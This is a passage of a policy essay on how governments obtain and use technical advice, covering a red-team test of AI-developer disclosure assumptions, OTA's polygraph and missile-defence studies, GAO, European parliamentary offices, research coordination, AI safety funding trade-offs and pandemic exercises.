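The red team first makes the sentence precise. It defines a dangerous capability as one that gives people without specialist training substantial help in causing mass casualties or disabling essential services. It defines "in time" as at least 30 days between the company telling the government and anyone outside the company being able to use the model. These definitions don't cover earlier theft of the model or harm from its use inside the company, so the red team notes in its brief that the plan needs to address those separately.

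It then explains why officials believe the assumption. Companies would suffer badly if they hid something and people died. Some already let CAISI test their models voluntarily, and OpenAI raised its published risk ratings in all three categories during 2025. These are good reasons to expect some disclosure, but they don't show how long a company knew about a capability before reporting it.

Timely disclosure requires four things to go right. The probabilities below are invented, and each assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded.

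| Step | How it could fail | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|
| The company tests for the capability early enough | Its tests cover only familiar dangers | 90% |
| It recognises what the result means | The result is ambiguous, or staff underestimate how much the model helps a novice | 85% |
| It decides to tell the government | Disclosure could delay a launch or bring lawsuits | 90% |
| It does so at least 30 days before release | Managers order one more round of tests first | 80% |

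Multiplying the four probabilities gives about 55 percent, so an official could think every step likely even though all four together are only slightly more likely than not. Adding companies also lowers the odds. If each of five developers independently had a 90 percent chance of disclosing in time, the chance that all five would do so would be only 59 percent. An American company's warning may also provide only a few extra months if a foreign developer then reaches the same capability and publishes the weights.

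The brief includes a request for evidence that could prove the red team wrong. For each serious capability found so far, companies would give the dates of the first worrying test result, the internal decision about it, the report to government and the release. If nearly all the reports, including the embarrassing ones, came within two weeks of the first result, the red team would withdraw most of its objection. By red-teaming the models, outsiders could show what the companies' own tests had missed. The red team would also run a half-day exercise in which officials play the managers of a company three weeks from a launch, with an unclear test result and a rival about to release first.

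After reading the brief, the minister can keep the assumption, require companies to report within a fixed time, or prepare for an emergency that comes without warning. The official in charge of the plan has two weeks to reply in writing, and the minister hears both sides together. The red team also files a forecast giving a 35 percent chance that, by the end of 2027, reliable evidence will emerge that a developer knew of such a capability and released the model without giving any government 30 days' notice. Someone outside the red team scores the forecast in January 2028.

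## How legislatures get technology assessed

A minister who accepts a red team's findings can change the plan the same week, but a legislature has hundreds of members with opposing aims. An adviser who tells them what to do will lose the trust of those who disagree, so a legislature needs an adviser whose facts both sides will accept. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) filled that role for Congress from 1972 to 1995.

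OTA's budget grew from $2 million in 1974 to $21.3 million in 1995. Congress capped OTA's permanent staff at 143, but some counts include temporary specialists and reach about 200. OTA produced roughly 750 publications, including full assessments, background papers and workshop proceedings.

### From a request to a report

In February 1983 Jack Brooks, the Democrat who chaired the House Committee on Government Operations, and Frank Horton, its senior Republican, asked OTA whether polygraph tests work. A polygraph records a person's breathing, blood pressure and sweating during questioning, and an examiner infers from the changes whether the person is lying. A month later President Reagan signed an order that let agencies require employees to take the test in leak investigations and penalise those who refused. The Defense Department also wanted to use the test to screen people with access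 to its most secret programmes.

Only a committee chair, OTA's governing board or its director could start a study. In practice, the chair and the senior member of the other party usually asked together, as Brooks and Horton did. According to OTA's *The Assessment Process*, staff first checked that they had the resources and that interest was broad and bipartisan. The director then sent a proposal to the board, which decided whether to go ahead. The board had six senators and six representatives, drawn equally from the two parties.

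Next the staff chose an advisory panel. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) report *Scientific Validity of Polygraph Testing* (1983) lists 12 members, including David Lykken, the test's best-known scientific critic; David Raskin, one of its leading defenders; the president of a polygraph firm; and a trade union official. Panels met two or three times to criticise plans and drafts, but OTA didn't ask them to agree and took sole responsibility for the conclusions. Lykken and Raskin would probably never have signed the same text, but each could point out where a draft was unfair to his side.

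Leonard Saxe, a Boston University psychologist whom OTA had hired for the project, was the lead author. The CIA, the FBI, the American Polygraph Association and a civil liberties group, among others, supplied information or commented on drafts. OTA published the study in November, nine months after the request. The work was fairly quick because the study was a technical memorandum on one scientific question. A full assessment took one to two years, and the board reviewed it before release.

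A full OTA assessment also set out options for Congress. If a committee asked about electricity for AI today, such a report might compare faster permits for power lines, a rule that data centres pay for their own generation, and leaving the matter to the states. It would explain who gains and loses under each option but would not recommend one. Andrew Marshall had a similar rule against recommendations at the Office of Net Assessment. Jon Peha, a Carnegie Mellon professor quoted by the Congressional Research Service, argued that offering options without recommendations made OTA more useful to many members than the National Academies, which usually gather experts to agree on what Congress should do.

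### What the polygraph study found

Saxe's team examined the test's validity, meaning how accurately it separates truth from deception. Average accuracy in six earlier reviews had ranged from 64 to 98 percent. In the 24 studies that met the team's minimum scientific standards, the share of guilty people whom examiners correctly identified ranged from about 35 to 100 percent.

Much of the confusion came from treating different uses of the polygraph as one. In a criminal investigation, police usually test a few suspects about a particular event, and there the polygraph did better than chance, though with substantial errors. Screening means testing many people who aren't suspected of anything. The team found only four relevant studies of screening, all with serious flaws, and concluded that the evidence didn't establish the test's validity for that use.

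The intelligence agencies reasonably replied that, in a 1980 survey, they had found the polygraph their most productive method of background investigation. But people often confess before or after the test because they expect the machine to catch them. These confessions show that the polygraph is useful, but not that it is accurate, since a fake machine might produce them too.

In the study, the Office of Technology Assessment calculated what would happen if one employee in 1,000 were guilty and the test were 99 percent accurate. The test would probably catch the guilty person, but it would also flag about 10 innocent ones, so someone who failed would have only about a 1 in 11 chance of being guilty. At 90 percent accuracy, about 100 innocent people would fail.

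Brooks's committee, the House Committee on Government Operations, gave the study a separate section in its own report on the administration's plans. In 1984 the administration suspended the polygraph part of Reagan's order, and Congress let the Defense Department try out polygraph screening but limited the number of tests. A 1988 law then stopped most private employers from using lie detectors to choose staff. The study was only one influence on these decisions. The committee had already concluded in 1965 and again in 1976 that the evidence for the polygraph was inadequate, so OTA gave it better grounds for a view it already held.

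In October 1999, four years after closing OTA, Congress required polygraph tests for 13,000 Energy Department employees, although OTA's 1983 study had doubted the test's value for screening. A year later it extended the programme to about 20,000. After nuclear weapons scientists protested, Congress asked the National Academy of Sciences in 2001 to review the evidence (Congressional Research Service, 2003). The academy also doubted the test's value for screening, and in October 2006 the department stopped using it to screen people without a specific cause, according to the Congressional Research Service (2007). OTA might not have prevented this, because Congress was reacting to a spy scandal and the 1983 study was still available, but no one on the congressional staff had the job of reminding members about it.

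### The missile-defence dispute

In 1984 the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) published a background paper by the physicist Ashton Carter, later defense secretary, on shooting down Soviet missiles from space. President Reagan had proposed a shield that would make nuclear missiles obsolete. Carter concluded that a perfect or nearly perfect defense was too remote a prospect to base policy on.

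The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused OTA of putting the political goal of discrediting the programme ahead of balanced analysis, and of revealing sensitive information. Experts from the programme's own office and from Los Alamos, a nuclear weapons laboratory, questioned Carter's technical accuracy. OTA's director, John Gibbons, asked three outside analysts to review the paper. They praised it and advised against withdrawing it, but Heritage objected that the reviewers were already unsympathetic to missile defence. Gibbons would have had a stronger reply if one of the reviewers had been a respected supporter of the programme, as OTA had arranged on the polygraph panel.

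Carter's central judgment has held up. Four decades later the United States can intercept small numbers of missiles but has no shield that could stop a large Russian attack. Congress kept funding the programme, but for 1985 it approved about $1.4 billion of the $1.8 billion Reagan requested. Many members already had doubts about the programme's cost and its effect on arms control, so the cut can't be credited to Carter. The damage to OTA is easier to trace. In 1988 Senator Jesse Helms was still citing its work on missile defence as proof that it was not an objective scientific body.

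### Why Congress closed it

Republicans won both houses in November 1994 after promising smaller government, and they wanted to start with Congress itself. OTA was a convenient target because closing it would remove an entire agency, although its budget was under 1 percent of what Congress spent on itself. Amo Houghton, a Republican, proposed cutting that budget from $22 million to $15 million and moving the work into the Congressional Research Service. The House adopted a transfer, but the Senate's appropriations committee objected that the merger would harm the research service, and the final law closed OTA. The wish to save money explains why Congress looked for something to cut, but not why it rejected the compromise.

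Slow delivery had been a complaint for years. Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, said later that reports often came well after the decisions they were meant to inform. Each Congress lasts two years, so if a committee requested a study in the third month and OTA took 18 months, the report would arrive with three months left. But OTA was also slow in the 1980s, when Congress kept increasing its budget, so slowness can't explain why OTA closed when it did.

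OTA's admirers prefer to blame its closure on partisanship. Newt Gingrich, the new Speaker, "particularly despised" the office, partly because it had cast doubt on conservative ideas, according to a magazine article quoted in *Bring back the OTA* (Duffany, 2025). OTA's work on missile defence certainly made it enemies. Yet some conservatives tried to save it, including Henry Hyde in the House and Senator Chuck Grassley, who later pursued the Office of Net Assessment over its contracts. Grassley had sat on OTA's board since 1987 and made much the same case for independent advice as Senator Bartlett had in 1963.

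OTA's decisive weakness was probably that too few members of Congress used it directly. Committee chairs and board members like Grassley could see its work up close, while ordinary members mostly received summaries. After the 1994 election every committee had a new chair, and dozens of new members had never used the office. The Congressional Research Service, which answers questions from any member, survived. So did the General Accounting Office, despite losing about a quarter of its budget. Those two agencies were also larger and older, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having more users, but this explanation fits the evidence better than hostility to science does.

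### Did it save money?

OTA's supporters often say it paid for itself many times over. They credit OTA's study of the Social Security Administration's computer purchases with saving $368 million, and its warnings about the Synthetic Fuels Corporation with saving tens of billions. The first claim is plausible, because it concerns one purchase that an agency changed. The second is much weaker. Congress set up the corporation in 1980 to subsidise fuel from coal and shale, and had plenty of other reasons to close it five years later, including cheaper oil and management scandals. The savings estimate also counts money that Congress authorised but might never have spent.

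The Government Accountability Office (GAO), formerly the General Accounting Office, can make a better case for its savings because it gives recommendations and checks whether agencies follow them. In *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (Brown, 2026), its acting head reported $62.7 billion in financial benefits for 2025. Such figures also depend on judgment, but each starts from a recommendation and a later action. OTA's rule of offering options instead of recommendations protected it from charges of taking sides, but left it with no equivalent list and little proof of its value when it needed some.

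The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) measured its influence mainly by asking readers. For *Policy Analysis at OTA* (1993), five OTA staff members examined 18 reports, interviewed current congressional staff and had four former staffers evaluate 12 reports. Almost everyone praised the work, and some called OTA the best policy group in government. They also complained that reports took too long to produce and to read. Eight of the 18 reports had no index, and in some the policy options were almost impossible to find. The reviewers were frank, but OTA's managers had picked the 18 reports, and readers' satisfaction doesn't show that the reports changed any votes.

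### GAO takes over

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) began assessing technology in 2002 and set up a dedicated team of 49 people in 2019. GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025) projected a team of 175 for 2025, but that was before the latest staff losses. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* (2026) puts the team at more than 100. FedScoop's *GAO’s IT division has been ‘hard hit’ by departures* (2026) reported that almost 200 people had left GAO as a whole, and GAO's acting head warned that new work might take longer to start.

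Between 2019 and February 2025 the team published 32 technology assessments, eight of them on AI. By then it had also published five Spotlights on AI, which are two pages long and usually take three months. More recent work covers the environmental and human effects of generative AI. GAO advised committees and members' offices on AI at least 67 times in 2023 and 2024. In July 2024 its experts commented on a draft AI bill for a committee chair in less than 24 hours, faster than OTA's formal process allowed.

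Critics worry that GAO's auditing culture doesn't suit open-ended questions. Auditors usually have a clear standard for judging whether an agency followed a rule or wasted money, but there is no standard for how AI tutors should change schools. GAO has partly addressed this concern by hiring 42 people with doctorates and including policy options in its assessments. A harder problem is that the team depends on the budget of a much larger agency. When a House bill proposed a deep cut to GAO's funding in 2025, the agency's head warned that it would have to stop all technical assistance to Congress and cut back its science work.

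Attempts to bring back OTA itself have failed for three decades. Its founding law is still in force, so Congress would only need to fund it and appoint a board. Congress revived another small agency that way in 2009, 14 years after defunding it. The House approved $6 million for OTA in 2019, less than a fifth of its last full budget after inflation, but the Senate removed the money. A bill to modernise the office had 51 co-sponsors in that Congress, only one of them a Republican. It had 31 in the next Congress and 11 in the one after. In May 2025, 34 House Democrats asked for $6 million again. Zach Graves, who has argued for revival since 2018, told Transformer that a modern equivalent would cost closer to $100 million a year.

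The newest proposals would build on GAO. In July 2026 the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress had set up, was looking for sponsors for two draft bills. The *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* would give GAO's science team a basis in law for 10 years and $13.4 million a year. That would pay for fewer than 60 people at GAO's average cost per employee, so it would be an improvement only if it added to the team's existing budget. The *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* would create a science adviser for Congress, whom the leaders of both houses would jointly appoint for five years. Members would have one person to call, but an adviser who needs the approval of both houses' leaders may have good reason to avoid subjects like missile defence.

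### Britain and Germany

Some European parliaments set up offices modeled on OTA and kept them. Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, which serves both houses, began in 1989 with private donations, and Parliament made it permanent in 2001. Its best-known product is the POSTnote, a briefing that for most of the office's history was four pages long and took three or four months to produce. An adviser or a visiting doctoral student reads the research, interviews people on different sides and sends the draft to outside reviewers. The note doesn't recommend a policy. In January 2024 the office published one on the policy implications of AI, a few weeks after a longer explainer on the technology.

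Germany's parliamentary technology office, founded in 1990, works more like OTA. A research institute in Karlsruhe runs it under contract, so the researchers are not parliament's employees. Members from each party group steer its projects for the parliament's research committee and try to agree on the subjects. Large studies can take two years, but the office published a study of ChatGPT within six months of the system's launch. Transformer counts that study among the first parliamentary studies of generative AI anywhere.

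The British office reaches every member cheaply, while the German one can examine a subject in depth and lets every party help choose it. Neither depends on a few powerful committee chairs, as OTA did. But their survival doesn't prove they have much influence. In both countries ministries draft most important laws, so a study with unwelcome findings is less likely to disrupt a bill that members wrote themselves. A parliament may also find it easy to keep an office that costs little and seldom embarrasses anyone.

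### Can a slow study help with AI?

A report on what AI models can do would be out of date before OTA's reviewers finished with it. Even specialist forecasters keep revising their dates for advanced AI. Legislators also can't wait for the review. State legislators introduced 1,346 AI bills in 2026, by Transformer's count.

Other parts of the subject change slowly. Power lines take years to build, so a careful study of who should pay for them would still be useful in 2028. The polygraph calculation is as correct now as it was in 1983, and it also applies to AI. If one chatbot user in a million wants help making a biological weapon, and a filter correctly classifies 99 percent of users, it would flag about 10,000 innocent people for each guilty one. A legislature deciding whether companies must report flagged users to the police needs to know this regardless of which model is newest.

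Shorter formats give up different things.

| Format | Usual time | Main sacrifice |
|---|---|---|
| OTA full assessment | 1–2 years | It may miss the vote |
| German study of ChatGPT | Under 6 months | Little evidence yet on real effects |
| British POSTnote | 3–4 months | Little room to compare policy options |
| GAO Spotlight | About 3 months | Two pages, so little of the evidence behind a claim |
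| GAO advice to a committee | As little as 24 hours | No outside review, and usually no public text |

A two-page note on the polygraph could have given the range of accuracy and perhaps the calculation. Its author would probably not have had time to sort through the research and find that only four studies dealt with screening, which the Defense Department's plan depended on. An adviser answering within a day can only pass on what somebody has already worked out. GAO could comment on an AI bill overnight in 2024 because its staff had been studying AI for years. If Congress paid only for the quick answers, their quality would eventually fall.

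A legislature could divide an AI study by how fast each part goes out of date. One team could spend a year on liability, electricity or the reliability of safety tests, with a panel of opponents like the one Lykken and Raskin sat on. Another could update a few pages on current capabilities every three months and note which of the longer study's conclusions no longer hold. Committees would then have something reliable to read in the week of a vote. But the second team would need recent test results, many of which belong to the companies the bill would regulate.

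## How science councils steer research money

The Office of Technology Assessment could tell Congress that only four relevant studies of polygraph screening existed, but it couldn't fund another. American presidents mostly rely on officials with no research budgets of their own to fill such gaps.

Suppose the Energy Department and the Pentagon both fund research on more efficient chips, and neither funds research on large electrical transformers, which data centres also need. An adviser can tell the president in writing that transformer research should get $50 million. A coordinator can bring the two agencies together, show them the overlap and ask one to switch. If both refuse because chips matter more to their missions, the coordinator has to give up or appeal to someone more powerful. An official who controls the budget can hold back $50 million of the chip money until one agency agrees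 to switch.

In the US government, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) advises the president, and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) coordinates science policy across agencies. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) decides what goes into the president's budget request, and Congress appropriates the agencies' money.

### From advice to appropriation

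PCAST's volunteer members write reports for the president. *Billionaires, chip makers and one physicist* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) notes that the council has no formal role in decisions. Its influence therefore depends on who writes and reads its reports. The physicist John Martinis is the only university scientist among the 13 members appointed in March 2026. *White House Announces PCAST Members* (Taylor, 2026) reports that in President Trump's first term, eight of 15 members came from universities, and most of those from industry ran research divisions or were chief technology officers. Nearly all the new members are current or former chief executives. They can tell a president what companies plan to build, but probably know less about the research that companies won't pay for, where public money matters most.

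The heads of OSTP and OMB send agencies the president's priorities in an annual memo. Agencies pay attention to it mainly because the budget director signs it. FABBS's *White House Issues FY27 Science and Technology Priorities* (2025), from a federation of behavioural and brain science associations, notes that the memo usually comes in August, while agencies are drafting their budget requests. For fiscal 2027, Vought and Kratsios (2025) issued *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Administration Research and Development Budget Priorities* on 23 September. Agencies normally send OMB their requests that month, so the memo probably came too late to shape many first drafts. Kratsios and Vought issued the next memo on 21 July 2026, which gave agencies more time.

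Committees of agency officials then compare plans under the National Science and Technology Council, a cabinet-level body that President Clinton set up in 1993. The committees write joint strategies, list existing projects and sometimes arrange for two agencies to fund one programme. But each official still works for an agency and has little to gain from giving up part of its budget.

OMB reviews the requests in the autumn. Most of its examiners cover particular agencies, so the person who reads the National Science Foundation's (NSF's) plans for computing may never see the Energy Department's. To show the whole field, the committee's staff add up every agency's planned spending on it in a table and publish that as a supplement to the president's budget. The table mostly records decisions that the agencies and OMB have already made.

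Congress divides annual spending among 12 bills, each written by a different subcommittee, so it doesn't vote on the table either. NSF competes for money with NASA and the federal prisons in one bill, and the Energy Department's supercomputers compete with dams and harbours in another. If NSF pays for a laboratory and the Energy Department pays for the experiments in it, Congress can fund the experiments and cut the laboratory without anyone intending it.

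Making AI a high priority doesn't guarantee it more money, because an agency could comply by giving AI a larger share of a much smaller budget. *AI and Quantum Among Top White House R&D Priorities for FY2027* (McKenzie, 2025) reported that the September 2025 memo put AI and quantum science near the top. The president had already asked Congress to cut NSF, which funds much of the country's academic computer science, from about $9 billion to $3.9 billion for fiscal 2026. *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts*, from the mechanical engineers' society ASME, reported that Congress preserved most research funding that year and that the administration proposed large cuts again for 2027.

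### Computing and nanotechnology

The High-Performance Computing Act of 1991 set up one of the longest-running programmes for coordinating research across agencies. The programme began with about $490 million of existing work, and the first President Bush asked for $638 million for its first full year. By 2010 the agencies' combined budget table listed about $4.3 billion.

A National Research Council committee led by the computing pioneers Frederick Brooks and Ivan Sutherland reviewed the programme in 1995. It wanted to strengthen the coordination office but keep the agencies' cooperative arrangement, in which no single manager chose the projects. It complained that nobody had yet appointed the outside advisory committee that the 1991 law required.

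PCAST's 2010 review found that much of the $4.3 billion in the table paid for computers and software that other sciences used, such as biological databases, and did little to advance computing. A minister who read only the total would have thought the field much better funded than it was. Because someone had examined what the agencies were counting, PCAST could argue that new computing research needed at least another $1 billion a year.

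The National Nanotechnology Initiative, which coordinates research on materials and devices a few billionths of a metre across, began with $464 million in fiscal 2001 and later grew to about $2 billion a year. Agencies have spent more than $40 billion under it. Its best-known gap was in safety research. Tiny particles can behave differently in the body from larger pieces of the same substance, but most of the agencies involved wanted to invent things with them and had less reason to study the risks.

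In 2006 the agencies reported spending $37.7 million, or 3 percent of their nanotechnology money, on research mainly about those risks. GAO examined the 119 projects behind that figure and found that 22 were mainly about something else. Those 22 accounted for about 18 percent of the reported spending, so the true figure was closer to $31 million. The National Research Council then criticised the initiative's safety strategy for lacking clear goals and a plan to reach them. In 2012 it attributed part of the problem to the initiative's structure, in which the coordinators had no authority over budgets and nobody was accountable for carrying out the strategy.

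Even so, the agencies reported $90 million of safety research in 2010, more than twice what they reported in 2006. Outside critics can evidently shift some money without holding a veto, although in this case it took years and the spending categories remained unreliable.

Both programmes are easier to defend for what agencies shared than for the duplication they avoided. In a 2020 review, the National Academies valued the nanotechnology network of 16 university sites, where researchers could use instruments that few institutions could afford alone. The reviews contain much more about gaps and misreported spending than about duplication, which is hard to define because two laboratories doing the same experiment may be wasting money or checking each other's work. The reviews also do not establish how much the agencies would have spent on nanotechnology without an initiative.

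### JASON and the Defense Science Board

The government has often asked JASON to judge whether programmes are technically sound, which budget tables don't show. JASON is a group of a few dozen scientists, mostly academics, that began advising the government in 1960. It chooses its own members, so an official who dislikes its conclusions can't appoint allies to the next study. The non-profit MITRE Corporation handles its contracts and administration.

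Some of JASON's advice concerns how to run research. In 2009 it told the Pentagon that its basic research was "broken". The Federation of American Scientists' article *JASON* quotes the report's complaint that technically literate programme officers, who used to seek out remarkable researchers, had left. The National Science Foundation later asked the group how to design a programme on research security, and JASON advised that the programme would need social scientists, according to COSSA's *JASON Releases Report on NSF's Pending Research on Research Security Program*.

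JASON's latest known study bears on a far larger sum. The United States plans to make at least 80 plutonium pits, the cores of its nuclear weapons, each year, partly because the plutonium in existing pits decays. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is in charge of the work, provisionally estimates that one of the two factories will cost $25 billion. The factories are urgent if old pits are about to fail, but otherwise Congress can take longer over the expense. JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026) found that the plutonium appeared "to be aging slowly" and that the changes so far did not call present weapons performance into question.

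NNSA at first tried to withhold even the unclassified summary, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Unredacted Congressional Study Undermines NNSA Rationale for Nuclear Core Production* (2026). Liang (2026) reported in *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are 'Aging Slowly'* that NNSA released the summary in August but withheld the full report. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposes the factories, took the findings as evidence that they are not urgent. That is a fair reading, but JASON also recommended establishing the capacity to make pits in case problems appear later.

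JASON is vulnerable because it depends on whichever agency will pay for its work. In 2019 the Pentagon's research chief, Mike Griffin, refused to renew its contract. Defense Daily reported that NNSA kept the group going with a $5 million deal for three studies, which it later extended for up to a year. Congress told the Pentagon to make a new arrangement, and the *Conference report to Accompany S. 1790* (2019) envisaged one agreement covering many studies. The Pentagon then requested no money for it, so the House added $3 million, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *JASON Abides* (2020). The March 2026 plutonium study shows that JASON still works for NNSA, but it is less clear whether it now has a Pentagon contract.

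The Defense Science Board no longer exists as a separate body. Founded in 1956, it gave the defense secretary outside advice on technology, including the study of red teams described earlier. On 29 January 2026, Pete Hegseth approved its merger with the Defense Innovation Board, a newer group with closer ties to the technology industry. The Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) promised "speed and clarity" in *War Department Boards Merge to Form New Science, Technology and Innovation Board* (2026).

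The new board has plenty of technical knowledge. The Department of War lists doctorates for 15 of the 33 appointees, and two, Steven Walker and Victoria Coleman, used to run DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. But Hegseth approved the appointments, whereas JASON picks its own members. The department also said that the merger would replace "competing recommendations" with one voice. Competing recommendations are inconvenient for a secretary who needs to decide quickly, but they can reveal that the experts disagree.

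The board's early work was narrow. At a closed three-day meeting in May, it considered whether a missile test site in the Marshall Islands should join an official list of major test ranges, according to the Department of Defense's *Science, Technology and Innovation Board; Notice of Federal Advisory Committee Meeting* (2026). Congress had ordered that study. The board has also taken on the Pentagon's software problems, but it is too early to tell whether it will examine subjects as broad as its predecessor did. The merger came as Congress moved to cut the Pentagon's support for basic research at universities by nearly 5 percent, according to Washington Technology's *New Pentagon science-and-innovation board arrives as administration cuts research funding* (2026).

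### Coordinating AI research

The National AI Initiative Act, which became law in January 2021, applied the familiar model to AI by providing for a coordinating office in the White House, a committee of agencies, and an outside panel called the National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC). It also directed NSF to fund AI research and directed NIST, the standards agency, to write voluntary guidance on managing risk.

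The structure has been weak in practice. In January 2025 a draft report by NAIAC urged the incoming administration to "fully staff and resource" the White House office, which suggests that earlier administrations hadn't. The panel also wanted a cross-agency body to set priorities for AI research money, although the law had created an interagency committee four years before. A year later, *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a House Science Committee background paper for a hearing, described OSTP as the body coordinating AI policy. Congress was considering how to renew the 2021 law. A new national strategy for AI research was still pending, though the government had sought public comments on it in April 2025.

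The AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed CAISI, NSF and DARPA to favour research on interpretability (working out how a model reaches its answers), control (keeping AI systems under human direction) and robustness against attack. But the plan couldn't appropriate money for this work. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) checked all 103 recommendations in August 2026 and found public evidence that agencies had completed seven, partly carried out 54 and were working on nine. It couldn't verify the other 33.

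Recommendations made the least progress when they needed appropriations, construction or sustained cooperation among agencies. For example, the plan called for OSTP to arrange a way for companies that make DNA to order to warn one another about suspicious customers. The Wilson Center found no sign of such a system, though some of the work may be secret. Shared equipment did better, as it had in nanotechnology. The National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers computing power and data, has drawn on 13 agencies and 28 private contributors and supported more than 600 research teams.

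The National Security Commission on AI, a temporary body created by Congress, proposed a stronger coordinator, the Technology Competitiveness Council, in its final report of March 2021. The council would have sat in the White House under the vice president and written a national technology strategy covering security, the economy and science. A vice president can settle disputes between departments, while a science adviser can only report them. But the council would still have depended on OMB and Congress for money, and on the vice president's interest for its influence. President Biden never set it up.

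UK AISI has less to coordinate because it awards grants itself. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for research on making AI systems behave as their developers intend. Grants can reach £1 million each, and some researchers also get computing power. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million and chosen its first 60 projects, in eight countries. The institute publishes a list of open problems and invites mathematicians, economists and others who have never worked on AI safety to apply. An American coordinator with the same list would have to persuade several agencies to adopt it.

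The British fund is still tiny compared with NSF. It also accepts support from Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models UK AISI tests. Their money lets the institute pay for more research, but the institute should be able to show that donors don't influence which projects it picks or how it reports test results.

### How a forecast changes a portfolio

Suppose a science council has $100 million to spend on AI safety research in 2027. Which projects it should fund depends on when AI will be able to replace the best human researchers. The table compares four kinds of project, using invented scores for how much good each would do per $10 million. Such AI arrives in 2028 on the short timeline and in 2036 on the long one.

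| Project | First useful results | Short timeline | Long timeline | Average if short is 20% likely | Average if short is 70% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring tools for current AI agents | Under 1 year | 8 | 3 | 4.0 | 6.5 |
| Independent tests of safeguards | 1 year | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Shared computers for universities | 2 years | 4 | 7 | 6.4 | 4.9 |
| Doctoral fellowships | 5 years | 0 | 10 | 8.0 | 3.0 |

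Each average is the sum of the two scores, each multiplied by the probability of its timeline. If the short timeline has a 20 percent probability, the average for monitoring tools is 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 3, or 4. Monitoring tools are useful mainly on the short timeline, since later AI systems may need different ones. Fellowships are useful only on the long timeline, because the students won't finish their training by 2028. Tests of safeguards are equally useful on both.

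When the chance of a short timeline rises from 20 to 70 percent, the order of the four projects reverses. A rise from 45 to 55 percent wouldn't change the first choice, because the tests rank first whenever the chance is between 40 and 60 percent. The council therefore only needs to know whether the chance is below 40 percent, between 40 and 60 percent, or above 60 percent, and forecasters could concentrate their arguments on those two thresholds.

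But the council shouldn't put all $100 million into the winner. The first $10 million for monitoring might pay for the best three teams, and the tenth $10 million for teams that nobody would otherwise have hired. Forecasts also change faster than laboratories can. A council that had followed the AI Futures Project's dates would have moved money towards fellowships during 2025 and away from them in 2026, when the new students had barely started. The council would do better to honour existing grants, redirect only new money, and keep a large share in work that is useful on either timeline.

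The scores may be wrong. If AI speeds up research, a mathematical project planned for six years might take two, and some of the long-term work would produce results sooner than assumed in the table. A red team could challenge that assumption before the council cancels anything.

### Does coordination narrow research?

The usual objection is that nobody can pick the important research in advance. Joseph Jewell, a Pentagon research official, told DefenseScoop (2026) that many useful technologies, such as the internet and lasers, came from investments that weren't aimed at them. If every agency follows one list, a researcher whose idea isn't on it has no other agency to ask for money.

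In the early 2000s most computer scientists thought neural networks, the basis of today's AI models, were a poor bet. But in 2004 CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, began funding a small group around Geoffrey Hinton. A central committee ranking AI research by expert opinion that year might well have left neural networks out. The White House seems to partly share this worry. Its *Science* (2026) calls for a research system that puts the individual scientist ahead of "legacy institutions", although it appeared on the same day as a memo setting out what every agency should favour.

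The objection is strong against giving one office control of all research money, but weaker against a coordinator who can only compare plans and ask for changes, because an agency can still fund an unfashionable idea it believes in. Having many funders doesn't guarantee variety. In 2006, about a dozen agencies were free to choose their own nanotechnology projects, and together they put about 3 percent of the money into finding out whether the materials were dangerous. Someone had to look at the whole list of projects to notice how small that share was. A council could protect unpopular ideas by asking each agency to keep perhaps a tenth of its AI research money for proposals outside the official priorities, with different reviewers choosing among them.

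## Why advice is used, ignored or shut down

Before a warning changes anything, an analyst has to notice the danger, a manager has to approve the wording, an adviser has to put the paper in front of the minister, and the minister has to decide that acting on it is worth the money. The warning can fail at any of these steps. The analyst may have no access to the minister, or the wording may be as vague as the "fair chance" that misled Kennedy over the Bay of Pigs. If nobody has to reply, the paper may be filed and ignored. Acting may cost too much, or the minister may doubt the warning because of earlier false alarms.

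Pandemic preparedness is a good test because Britain and the United States both rehearsed for a pandemic in the four years before Covid-19 and found they weren't ready.

### Two rehearsals

Public Health England's *Exercise Cygnus Report* (2017) describes an exercise testing how well the health service, local emergency planners and government departments would cope with pandemic flu. Over three days in October 2016, about 950 people acted out the seventh week of an outbreak. They concluded that Britain's plans and resources were not sufficient for a severe pandemic.

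That was clear, and ministers heard it. According to *Annex B*, the version of the report that the government later put online, the health secretary chaired one of the exercise's crisis meetings and the minister for the Cabinet Office chaired another. But the report listed 22 detailed lessons, and by June 2020 the government counted only eight as complete. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Full Report* (2024) ends its chapter on learning from such exercises with a section headed "A lack of action". Officials had moved from pandemic planning to preparing for a possible exit from the European Union without a deal. More urgent work had also delayed Cygnus itself, as its planners started in 2014 and then stopped to deal with Ebola. The government didn't publish the report until October 2020, months after The Guardian had obtained a copy, so for three years few outsiders could ask about the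 14 unfinished lessons.

Even if Britain had acted on all 22 lessons, its plan would still have been for flu. The public Covid inquiry concluded that the government had prepared for the "wrong" pandemic, according to Civil Service World's *Covid inquiry: groupthink and churn fuelled UK government's poor pandemic response*.

The American exercise, Crimson Contagion, ran from January to August 2019 under the Department of Health and Human Services. In its scenario, travellers brought a new strain of flu from China, 110 million Americans fell ill and 586,000 died. Federal officials disagreed about whether the health department or the Federal Emergency Management Agency was in charge. States didn't know how to ask for supplies, and the country couldn't make enough protective equipment. Officials finished a draft report in October 2019, about two months before Covid-19 appeared, and marked it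 as not for release.

Two months was too short to build mask factories, but the White House could have decided who was in charge at almost no cost. It was still moving leadership of the response from the health department to the emergency agency in March 2020.

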